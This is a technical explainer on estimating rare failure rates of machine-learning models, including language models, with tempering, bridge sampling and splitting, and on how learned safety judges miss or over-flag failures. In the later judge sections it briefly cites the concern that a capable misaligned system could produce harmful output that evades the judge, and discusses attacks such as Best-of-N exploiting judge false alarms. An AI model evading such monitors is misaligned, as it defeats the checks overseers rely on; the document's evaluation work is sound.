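# Estimating rare failure probabilities in machine learning models with adaptive tempering and bridge sampling

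## What is being estimated, and why plain sampling runs out

Rare-event estimation is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of outcomes too rare to count by ordinary testing. Physicists devised its first methods around 1950 to follow particles through shielding, and engineers and chemists have since adapted them to study structural collapse, communication networks and slow molecular reactions. Machine-learning models pose the same problem. A driving program may crash on one simulated road in a hundred thousand, and a chatbot may write something dangerous once in a million replies, so a tester who runs ten thousand cases of either will most likely see no failures.

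Adaptive tempering combined with bridge sampling is one way around this difficulty. Tempering moves a set of sample cases from typical behaviour toward failure in gradual steps, under a penalty that grows at each step. It is adaptive when the algorithm uses the current samples to set the size of the next step. Bridge sampling estimates the factor by which the probability shrinks at each step. The product of these factors, corrected for samples that still fall short of failure at the end, estimates the probability of failure.

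### The failure probability

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, write the quantity to estimate as

p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ).

Here X is a random case drawn from the base distribution P0, which determines how often each case arises. The score f(x) measures how safe case x is, with higher values safer. A case fails if its score is at or below the threshold γ, and the failure set contains all such cases. So p is the probability that a case drawn from P0 fails.

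One of their examples is CarRacing, a simulated driving task in which a learned driver sees only images of the track. A case x is a list of 24 numbers from which the simulator builds a track, f(x) is the reward the driver earns on it, and γ is 150. They compared two drivers whose average rewards over two million runs were almost the same, 903 and 899. The driver with the higher average had a failure rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the other's 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, so choosing between them on average reward would have meant picking the one that fails more often.

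For a language model, the randomness is usually in the output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) fixes a prompt and samples the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response under P0 is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A learned evaluator, the judge, then scores the response; whether it scores correctly is a separate problem. In one of the paper's tasks, the model writes a story and the rare event is a toxic story. The score R(x) rises with danger, and failure means R(x) ≥ γ*. Setting f = −R and γ = −γ* gives the definition above.

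Both examples take P0 as given, and p depends on that choice. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated P0 and the real environment could make people overconfident in a system. In the language-model example, the failure rate for one fixed prompt can also differ from the rate across all the prompts that users send. Suppose one prompt in a thousand produces a harmful reply once in a thousand tries, and the rest never do. The rate across all traffic is then one in a million, but the rate for any single prompt is either one in a thousand or zero.

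### Why one in a million matters

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If one reply in a million fails, that is about 2,500 failures a day. The volume has very likely grown since. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, which quotes a CNBC report of August 2025, gives a figure above three billion messages a day. Weekly users rose from roughly 700 million in July 2025 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to the table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If messages grew in step with users, the same failure rate would now produce roughly 4,000 to 5,000 failures a day.

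Testing before release covers far fewer messages than a model handles after release. At the mid-2025 rate of about 29,000 messages a second, a test of a million cases equals about 35 seconds of traffic. A developer could count failures after release, but only once those failures had reached users.

### The error of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N independent cases from P0, count the failures and divide by N. This is plain sampling, also called naive or direct Monte Carlo. It needs no tuning, runs in parallel and gives the right answer on average, but it is imprecise when p is small.

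The size of the error follows in three lines. Give each case the value 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. That value has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent cases, the estimate p̂, has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² puts the error in proportion to the thing measured, and yields the relative mean-square error:

E[(p̂/p − 1)²] = (1 − p)/(pN).

Its square root is the relative standard error. For p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative standard error of 10%, the right-hand side must equal 0.01, which gives N ≈ 100/p = 10⁸ cases.

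In this formula, pN is the expected number of failures, and for small p the relative standard error is one over its square root. A hundred failures give a relative standard error of 10%, and ten give about 32%. The number of successes hardly matters. Liu and colleagues say that an event with probability around 10⁻⁵ may take on the order of 10⁶ samples to estimate reliably. That many samples would contain about ten failures on average, so "reliably" here means with a relative standard error of about 32%.

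The driving example shows how much computation this takes. Sinha and colleagues used two million plain runs, at up to a minute each, to get reference values for the two drivers. The better driver should fail about 19 times in that many runs, which gives its estimated failure rate a relative standard error of 23%. That is precise enough to rank the drivers, but not to say with much confidence how far apart their failure rates are. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 10.5 million runs, or twenty years on one processor at a minute each.

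Plain sampling needs more draws as the system gets safer, and the number can rise steeply. In a toy case, x follows the standard normal distribution, the score is x itself, and failure means x ≤ −4. Then p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and a 10% error needs about 3.2 million draws. Moving the threshold to −5 raises that number to 350 million, and moving it to −6 raises it to 100 billion.

### What zero failures shows

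Most tests of a good system end with no failures. Plain sampling then gives an estimate of p̂ = 0, and the usual error bar is also zero because its variance formula uses p̂ in place of p. Together, these results imply certainty that the system never fails, which the tests don't establish.

A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the true failure rate p. If the N cases are independent, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. This probability falls to 0.05 when pN is about 3.0. Any rate above 3/N would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound on p. A million cases without a failure give a bound of three in a million, which at 2.5 billion messages a day still allows 7,500 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million cases without a failure. With only 100,000 cases,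 a system that fails once in a million would pass the test about nine times in ten.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent and come from P0. A hand-written test suite meets neither condition, so the bound does not apply to it.

Plain sampling does badly in this region, as a rocket simulation illustrates. Sinha and colleagues estimated how often a rocket misses its landing pad in random gusts, a failure with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, using between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls. Plain sampling should produce one or two failures in that many calls. Its relative mean-square error over ten trials was 1.10, which is worse than the error of exactly 1 that would result from always estimating zero.

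### A rate, a counterexample or a proof

Two alternatives to estimation are falsification, which searches until it finds a failing case, and verification, which tries to prove that none exists. Sinha and colleagues argue that both give less information than a failure rate, since each ends in a yes or a no. That seems right for a car in city traffic, because nobody doubts that some situation leads to a crash. It also holds for language models, because a model that samples its output gives every possible string a probability above zero unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens. A harmful reply is then always possible, and the open question is how often one occurs.

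The argument understates the value of verification when it succeeds, because a proof covers every case in its domain and no number of samples does that. But the tools need full access to the system and a description of it in a formal language, which realistic systems seldom have, and the guarantee holds only within the proof's domain. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this last limit with MountainCar, a small control task in which a car must climb a hill. Earlier researchers had proved that a neural-network controller earns a reward above 90 from every starting position in a certain range, provided the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover. In 50 million plain samples, the controller earned 90 or less at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

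Falsification has the opposite weakness, because its output cannot be turned into a rate. Sinha and colleagues use a two-dimensional example in which both coordinates are standard normal, and failure means that the first is at least 3 or at most −3 while the second is at least 3. The failure probability p can be computed exactly and is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. A search that follows the slope of the score downhill finds failures, but it squeezes the samples onto two diagonal lines, which have no area and therefore no probability under P0. The samples' final positions therefore cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. An estimator may also use the slope, provided it keeps track of how much probability it leaves behind as it moves the samples.

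### Importance sampling, normalising constants and Markov chains

Importance sampling is the simplest way to do this. It draws cases from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common, and weights each failure by its density under P0 divided by its density under the proposal. Cases that pass get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all draws is an unbiased estimate of p. In the toy case with failure at x ≤ −4, let the proposal be a normal distribution centred on −4. Half the draws now fail. A failure at −4 gets a weight of about 0.0003, and one at −5 gets about 0.000006. Around 450 draws give a 10% error, whereas plain sampling needs 3.2 million. But choosing a good proposal requires knowing where the failures are. If x ≥ 4 is also a failure, the true p doubles, yet this proposal will practically never produce a case on that side. The estimate then settles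 at half the true value, with a misleadingly small error bar.

The other methods start from an unnormalised density, a function ρ(x) that gives the relative likelihood of cases but doesn't sum or integrate to one. For the normal distribution, we can use ρ0(x) = exp(−x²/2). Setting this function to zero where x > −4 gives an unnormalised density for the failures alone. Even without normalising it, we can tell that a failure at −4 is 90 times as likely as one at −5, so most failures lie just past the threshold. Functions like this are easy to write down for real systems because they need only P0 and the score.

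The total area under such a function is its normalising constant, Z. For ρ0 it is 2.507, and for the part below −4 it is 0.0000794. Dividing the small area by the large one gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is p. Estimating a failure probability is therefore estimating a ratio of two normalising constants, and this ratio can be broken into factors. With intermediate thresholds at −1, −2 and −3, the factors are 0.159, 0.143, 0.059 and 0.023, all far larger than p. Ten thousand independent draws for each factor, 40,000 in all, would give p to within about 8%. Tempering uses a similar chain, with a soft penalty in place of the hard thresholds.

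That calculation assumes we have samples from each stage, for instance normal draws that all lie below −3. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) provides them. It starts from one sample, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that leaves the chosen distribution unchanged. In the most common version, where proposals are equally likely in either direction, it accepts every move to a point where ρ is higher. It accepts a move to a point where ρ is lower with probability equal to the ratio of the new ρ to the old. Suppose the target is the failures below −4 and the chain is at −4.2. It accepts a step to −4.1, accepts a step to −4.5 about 27% of the time, and rejects a step to −3.9 because ρ is zero there. The rule uses only the ratio, so we don't need to know Z. However, successive samples resemble each other, and a chain can stay in one region of failures for a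 long time without visiting others.

### Where the methods come from

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the first rare-event method in 1951, for particles crossing a barrier, and cited an unpublished report by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Their method, splitting, replaces a particle that has reached a promising region with several copies that share its weight. Bridge sampling began separately in physics, where Charles Bennett showed in 1976 how to estimate the free-energy difference between two systems, in effect the logarithm of a ratio of normalising constants, from samples of both. Xiao-Li Meng and Wing Hung Wong developed the approach for statisticians in 1996. In 2007, Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader published an adaptive form of splitting that uses the samples to set each level. Sinha and colleagues combined splitting and bridge sampling in 2020. They replaced the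 hard levels with a soft penalty, used the slope of the score to guide the MCMC moves, and warped the samples with a neural network so that neighbouring distributions overlap more. Liu and colleagues later adapted weighted ensemble, a relative of splitting that Huber and Kim had introduced for physical simulations in 1996, to language models. Their version copies promising half-written responses and thins out the ordinary ones. They contrast it with other 2026 work, by Angell and colleagues and by Dorman and colleagues, that uses importance sampling with a proposal under which the model produces the rare output more often.

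## Defining failure when a learned classifier is the judge

Every method in that history estimates the probability of whatever the score marks as a failure. When a learned judge supplies the score, the estimate is the rate at which the judge flags cases, and real failures may be a hundred times rarer than that. The gap depends on the judge's errors and on choices the tester makes before sampling.

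### Base distribution, score and threshold

For a language model, the base distribution P0 covers the prompt and the decoding settings as well as the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, the judge flagged its answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74% of them. The estimated failure rate also varied with the wording of the prompt. It was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.4 × 10⁻³ for the worst of 25 rewrites with much the same meaning. To estimate the rate across users, a tester therefore has to include the prompt in x and draw it from a realistic distribution.

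Angell and colleagues used two kinds of judge. The first, from the StrongREJECT benchmark that supplied the requests, gives each answer one of five values from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. The second was a general language model that rated each answer from 0 to 100, once for a trait such as sycophancy and once for coherence. An answer counted as a failure only if both ratings reached 50, which excludes gibberish. A sampler needs a single score, and the smaller of the two ratings works because it reaches 50 exactly when both do.

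If the system under test is a classifier, the tester may not need a judge. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. The sign of the margin shows whether the classifier has changed its answer, and the size of the margin shows how close the classifier is to changing it.

The choice of threshold can change the result more than sampling error does. In one story-writing task, Liu and colleagues took about a million plain samples and found a toxic-story rate of 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ at a threshold of 5 on their judge's scale, with a relative standard error of about 15%. The rate was 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ at a threshold of 4 and 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ at 3, about 6.6 times the rate at 5. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these thresholds, so the tester has to read cases on both sides of a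 candidate value and decide where real harm begins, preferably before seeing any estimate. If the definition changes later, only some methods allow the existing samples to be reused.

### Why the score must be graded

Tempering applies an exponential penalty to the distance between a case's score and the threshold, so cases closer to failure gain weight as β rises. A yes-or-no verdict gives every passing case the same penalty. If failures occur once in a million cases and the sampler starts with a thousand, probably none of them fails. All thousand then have equal weight however high β is, and the sampler finds a failure only by chance, as in plain sampling. A judge with five levels is only a little better, because most answers from a safe model will share the lowest level.

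A classifier's probability of harm is continuous, but it can be nearly flat where the sampler starts. Let s be the classifier's logit (its raw output) and h = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) its probability of harm. Failure means h ≥ 0.5, or equivalently s ≥ 0. Two harmless answers with logits of −14 and −10 have probabilities of harm of 0.0000008 and 0.000045, both almost exactly 0.5 below the threshold. With β = 1, a penalty on the probability gives the second answer only 0.0045% more weight than the first, whereas a penalty on the logit gives it e⁴, or about 55, times the weight. Raising β to 20,000 would make the difference in probability matter, but it would also give an answer with a 1% probability of harm about e¹⁹⁹ times the weight of either answer, and the samples would collapse onto a few cases.

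The slope of h with respect to s is h(1 − h), which is close to zero when h is near 0 or 1. Sinha and colleagues use the slope of the score to guide their samples, so a saturated probability would give them almost no direction. Rounding makes this worse because, in 32-bit arithmetic, the probability that a case is safe becomes exactly 1 once its logit is more than about 17 on the safe side. Code should therefore take the logit directly from the classifier rather than recompute it from the probability. Using the logit does not change p, because s rises whenever h does. In the notation used so far, f = −s and γ = 0.

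Even a logit helps only if it rises as cases get closer to failure. Liu and colleagues point out that a short opening may contain no evidence of how the response will end, so a score designed for finished text is not very informative when applied to the opening.

### Judges with random verdicts

A language-model judge that samples its output may flag an answer on one reading and pass it on the next. If the judge gives a fresh verdict at every comparison, the ratio in the MCMC acceptance rule becomes random, and the errors do not average out. For example, suppose cases A and B are equally likely under P0. The judge's verdict always gives A a weight of 0.3, but it gives B a weight of 1 half the time and 0.1 the other half. B's average weight is 0.55, so the chain should spend 65% of its time at B. If the chain proposes a switch at every step and the judge re-evaluates both cases each time,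 the chain accepts a move from A to B with probability 0.67 and a move from B to A with probability 0.65, so it spends only 51% of its time at B.

If the judge's verdicts vary on the same case, one solution is to fix the randomness by storing the first verdict on each case or by deriving the judge's random seed from the text. Setting the judge's temperature to zero does much the same, although hosted models can still vary between calls. The other solution is to include the seed in x, so that a case is an answer together with a seed, and the chain keeps the current seed until it accepts a new pair. The acceptance rule is exact again, but p now means the probability that a random answer fails when judged with a random seed. This can mislead when failures are very rare, because if the judge flags a plainly harmless answer for one seed in 10,000, the sampler can reach "failure" by changing only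 the seed.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

A judge with fixed verdicts still makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 10⁻⁴. The flagged rate is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × (1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

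Only about one in 112 flagged cases is a real failure. The flagged rate is a hundred times the true failure rate, even though the judge classifies 99.99% of all cases correctly. Better sampling cannot correct this, because it only reduces the random error in estimating the flagged rate of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates failure rates below a certain point and understates those above it. With the error rates in this example, that point is a true rate of about one in a thousand. For half the flagged cases to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 9 × 10⁻⁷. Measuring a rate that low is also a rare-event problem, since confirming it would take more than three million harmless cases, all read by people, with no false alarms.

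Published error rates are far higher than the ones in this example. For *SARSteer* (2025), a method for making audio-language models safer, annotators checked a judge's verdicts on 500 responses. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. All 43 wrongly flagged responses began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested something harmless. This is worrying for rare-event work because a well-trained model produces many such refusals. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, but agreed less with human labels overall. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that different judges give contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that judges are better at recognising violence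 than unsafe financial advice.

The largest of these audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the outputs that the StrongREJECT judge flagged. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but its counts and its description of the human ratings both support the 22% figure.) On average, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. That subset was unusually hard because StrongREJECT had already filtered out the obvious refusals.

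These error rates can't be used directly in the formula for a different P0. A judge's false-positive rate under P0 is at most its flagged rate there, apart from a negligible factor of 1 − p. For the story prompt above, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ at a threshold of 5, however badly the judge performs on attacks. This bound does not determine how many of the flagged stories were toxic.

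### Correcting for known error rates

If the tester knows both error rates, the flagged-rate equation can be solved for p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With a for the flagged rate, q₁ for the sensitivity and q₀ for the specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), it is

p = (a + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

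In the example, the numerator is 1.009 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ and the denominator is 0.8999, which gives 10⁻⁶ as it should. In practice nobody knows q₀ and q₁ exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set of human-labelled cases.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a judge that barely beats chance. For rare failures, the numerator becomes a problem first, because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers and a small error in either can be larger than that difference. If the calibration set puts the false-positive rate 1% too high, at 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, the corrected estimate is negative. If it puts the rate 1% too low, the estimate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, about twice the true value. Knowing the rate to within 1%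 takes about 10,000 observed false alarms, and so about 100 million human labels. With that many labels, the tester could estimate p directly, without the judge, with a relative standard error of 10%.

Calibration sets are usually small by comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that decides whether two review comments make a similar point. The classifier was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968, so the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so a judge calibrated on so few examples cannot support a claim about failures in a million.

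A newer estimator, PPI++, starts from the human-labeled failure rate in the calibration set and adjusts it by the difference between the rates at which the judge flags cases in the two sets. It does not solve the problem either, because a few thousand calibration cases drawn from P0 would almost certainly contain no failures. Reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy changes with the model and the attack.

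### What a human audit can recover

Human labels are more useful when people read only flagged cases. The sampler supplies cases that the judge has flagged, and people read a random selection of them. Multiplying the flagged rate by the share that are real gives the rate of flagged, real failures. In the running example, 200 audited cases would hold about two real failures. One such audit in six would find none, and the relative standard error is about 75%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 11,200 readings, nearly 9,000 times fewer than the 100 million labels above. The rare-event sampler helps here because plain sampling would need about 110 million draws to collect that many flagged cases.

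A second, stricter judge can further reduce the number of cases the tester has to read. If it keeps 95% of the real failures and 2% of the false alarms, about 30% of the remaining cases are real failures, so the tester has to read about 330 cases to find a hundred. The tester should also read some of the cases the second judge rejects, to see which real failures it discards.

If samples have different weights, the auditor should select them in proportion to those weights, and near-copies from one MCMC chain count as little more than a single case. Readers' mistakes can also inflate the estimate. If about 1% of the audited cases are real failures and readers wrongly call 1% of the harmless ones harmful, an audit of 200 gains about two false failures and its estimate doubles. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. That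 rate is good for ordinary labelling but too low to pick out one real failure among a hundred false alarms.

Reading flagged cases cannot show how many failures the judge passed. In the example, these missed failures occur once in ten million cases, so reading passed cases at random would not find them. The flagged rate does not reveal them either. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.09 instead of 0.9, the flagged rate would fall by less than 1%, from 1.009 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.001 × 10⁻⁴. A sampler that targets flagged cases is also not designed to find missed failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged outputs because reading the rest would have exhausted the budget, so its audit cannot measure misses.

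*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how large this gap can be in a deployed, multi-turn ordering assistant for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction formula cannot help here because, with a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, its numerator and denominator are both zero. The misses came mostly from how the judge's output was recorded and used. In a later set of 220 conversations, the underlying judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. But it had no category for errors in the shopping cart or in order confirmation, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice". The gate also ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the system hung or broke a hard-coded rule, so a sampler aimed at that gate would have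 estimated the probability of those events rather than of the defects reviewers found.

Testers can measure the judge's sensitivity by planting known failures of each kind among the cases, and they can read cases that scored just below the threshold. Together, these checks still miss failures that nobody has thought of and that the judge scored well below the threshold. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge. An audited estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true failure rate, apart from sampling error and readers' mistakes.

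### Whether the sampler exploits the judge

A correct sampler draws flagged cases in proportion to their probability under P0, so it does not over-represent the judge's blind spots even though it pushes cases toward high danger scores. Suppose a harmless string of symbols receives the highest danger score of all and has probability 10⁻¹² under P0. A pure optimiser would end up at that string, but in the running example a correct sampler would draw it only about once in a hundred million flagged cases. The sampler would still draw the common false alarms, which make up 99% of what the judge flags, but it would not increase their share.

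Samplers are correct only in the limit of long runs. A chain that follows the gradient of the score can get stuck in a region of false alarms until the run ends. If independent runs produce different kinds of false alarm, or the same kinds in very different proportions, the chains have not mixed and the estimate is not yet reliable.

Evidence of exploitation comes mainly from attacks that search for a single success. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the output the judge scores as most harmful. If the judge's false-positive rate is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm even when every output is harmless. The audit found that a disproportionate part of Best-of-N's reported success came from such errors. A failure-rate estimator given the same harmless outputs would divide the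 number of flags by the number of tries and report 10⁻⁴, so its error would be only the false-positive rate.

This arithmetic also affects the finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one flagged answer to 74% of requests, because each request was tried 10,000 times and any try could produce a false alarm. The same judge flagged at least one answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms were spread evenly across requests, their rate for Olmo was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per answer. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, though the judge may err more often on Llama's answers.

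### Classifiers that stand in for an expensive test

Classifiers are also used in rare-event estimation as a fast substitute for a slow but trustworthy test. For example, a crash simulator determines whether two simulated cars collide. A classifier predicts the result, and the tester can check any prediction by running the simulator. The classifier's errors still matter, because a small shift in the boundary of a rare failure set changes p a great deal. In the toy case with failure at x ≤ −4, a classifier that puts the boundary at −3.9 is right on 99.998% of cases but overstates p by 52%.

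*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) focuses more on estimates that are too low. It proves that when a proposal misses one side of the failure set, as in the earlier toy case, the estimate can be far less than half of p without the problem showing in the error bar. With failures at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3 and the proposal centred on 4, the estimate is more than 40 times too low. The paper's method, Deep-PrAE, gives an upper bound on p instead of an unbiased estimate.

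The algorithm begins by collecting labelled cases with any rare-event sampler and training a neural network to separate failures from safe cases. It then adjusts the network's cut-off so that the learned failure set contains every true failure, though it may also include some safe cases. This step assumes that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme in all coordinates fails too, a property called orthogonal monotonicity. It follows that if a case at (3, 2) is safe, the whole rectangle between it and the origin is safe. The algorithm sets the cut-off so that everything the network classes as safe lies inside the union of these rectangles.

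The second stage finds dominating points, each the most likely failure in its part of the learned set. For standard normal inputs, the first is the failure closest to the origin. The algorithm draws a plane through this point, perpendicular to the line from the origin, and discards everything beyond the plane. It then finds the closest failure in what remains, and repeats until nothing is left. The proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on these points, so it covers every part of the learned set. Importance sampling from this mixture estimates the probability of the learned set, using the network in place of the simulator.

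An ordinary efficiency certificate requires the estimate to fall within a chosen relative error of the failure probability p with high probability, using a number of samples that grows only as a power of log(1/p). The relaxed efficiency certificate of Arief and colleagues requires only that the estimate not fall below p by more than that error. Under this criterion, a weak classifier makes the upper bound loose without making it false. However, the certificate does not limit how loose the bound can be, so a procedure that always returned 1 would satisfy it. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how tight it is in tests.

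In a two-dimensional problem with probabilities as small as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds contained the true value. A competing method that used a single fitted normal proposal found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. For a ten-step random walk, Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value. In a harder problem, failure was everything outside a five-dimensional ball, which has infinitely many dominating points. Deep-PrAE used 49 to 153 of them and still gave valid upper bounds, whereas fitted mixtures of 25 to 75 normals gave estimates that were too low.

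The most realistic test had an automated car follow a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes to the leading car's throttle. Plain sampling found no crash in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, against 5,644 for a version that used the rectangles directly without a neural network. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ took 1,000 simulator runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. But the true crash rate is unknown, and the guarantee depends on monotonicity, for which the evidence is a set of two-dimensional slices through a 15-dimensional space. The slices are consistent with monotonicity but do not prove it.

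They also tried a variant that runs the real test on each second-stage sample and counts only confirmed failures, much as a human audit checks a judge's verdicts. In the two-dimensional problem, this variant matched the best competing method, but its estimate has no certificate and can be too low.

Other learned boundaries are not designed to err on one side. Zhu and Estep (2026), in *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method*, place training points close to the edge of the failure set and approximate that edge with flat pieces, which reduces the number of runs needed from a computationally intensive model. Their chemical-reaction example has a failure probability of 0.30, so it does not show how the method performs on rare events. Deep-PrAE does not carry over directly to language, because no natural ordering makes one text more extreme than another in every coordinate.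 Arief and colleagues suggest learning a representation in which such an ordering holds, but leave that to future work.

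## Building the sequence of tempered distributions

Given a graded score and a failure threshold, the sampler needs a path of intermediate distributions from P0 to the failure set. In the toy case with failure at x ≤ −4, we could place intermediate thresholds at −1, −2 and −3 because we know the tail of the normal distribution. We don't know the tail of a real model's scores beforehand, so the algorithm has to choose the path using its own samples.

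### The product of ratios

Let ρ0 be an unnormalised base density with total mass Z0, and let Zfail be the part of that mass on the failure set, so that p = Zfail/Z0. Now add m intermediate densities with masses Z1 to Zₘ. Each new mass appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel in

p = (Z1/Z0) × (Z2/Z1) × … × (Zₘ/Zₘ₋₁) × (Zfail/Zₘ).

Sinha and colleagues build their estimator on this identity. Suppose every intermediate density agrees with ρ0 on the failure set. The last factor is then the probability of failure under the last distribution, Pₘ, and we can estimate it by the fraction of samples from Pₘ that fail, which we call the failing fraction. The estimate of p is the product of the m ratios and the failing fraction. A probability of one in a million can be the product of a dozen factors, each at least 0.3.

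### The exponential penalty

Tempering satisfies that condition with a penalty on the excess score, e(x) = max(f(x) − γ, 0), which measures how far a case is from failing. The tempered density is

ρₖ(x) = ρ0(x) × exp(−βₖ e(x)).

A failing case has an excess of zero, so it keeps its base density at every β. A passing case loses more density the further it is from failing. At β = 0 the density is the base density, and as β grows without limit only the failures remain. Because the penalty does not affect failures, they occur in the same proportions relative to one another under the last distribution as under P0, which an audit of flagged cases requires.

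A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the excess score can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with base probabilities 0.001, 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9. The failure probability is 0.001, and the mass at strength β is

Z(β) = 0.001 + 0.009e^(−β) + 0.09e^(−2β) + 0.9e^(−3β).

At β = 3 this comes to 0.00178, so failures make up 0.001/0.00178, or 56%, of the tempered distribution. If a sampler moved to this distribution in one step, by drawing 1,000 cases from P0 and reweighting them, the sample would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. A single failure would carry more than half of the total weight. Smaller steps avoid this because the sampler can refresh its cases with MCMC moves after each step.

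### Hard levels in splitting and subset simulation

Multilevel splitting uses the same product with a different set of densities. It keeps ρ0 for cases that score at or below a level and sets the density to zero for the rest, then lowers the level until it reaches γ. Each ratio is the share of samples that score at or below the next level.

In the classical form described in *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021), the tester chooses the levels beforehand, and every sample that reaches a level splits into a fixed number of copies. If one sample in ten passes each level, splitting each survivor into five halves the population at every level, so it soon dies out, while splitting each into twenty doubles it. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a given number of levels, the estimate has the smallest variance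 when every level passes the same share of samples. But placing the levels that way requires knowing the tail probabilities that the tester is trying to estimate.

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, avoids this by setting the levels from the samples. The algorithm draws N cases, sets the first level at the score that the best tenth of them reach, discards the others, and runs MCMC from the survivors until it has N cases past that level. It repeats this until the next level would reach γ. Adaptive multilevel splitting is the same scheme, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two names as interchangeable, though users tend to set it up differently. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) describes it as removing the k worst of n samples at each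 step and replacing them. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased for any k, provided the replacements are exact independent draws, which MCMC only approximates. Keeping the best tenth reaches a one-in-a-million event in six levels. Removing the worst tenth, as Sinha and colleagues did when they used splitting for comparison, takes about 131 steps, each requiring much less computation.

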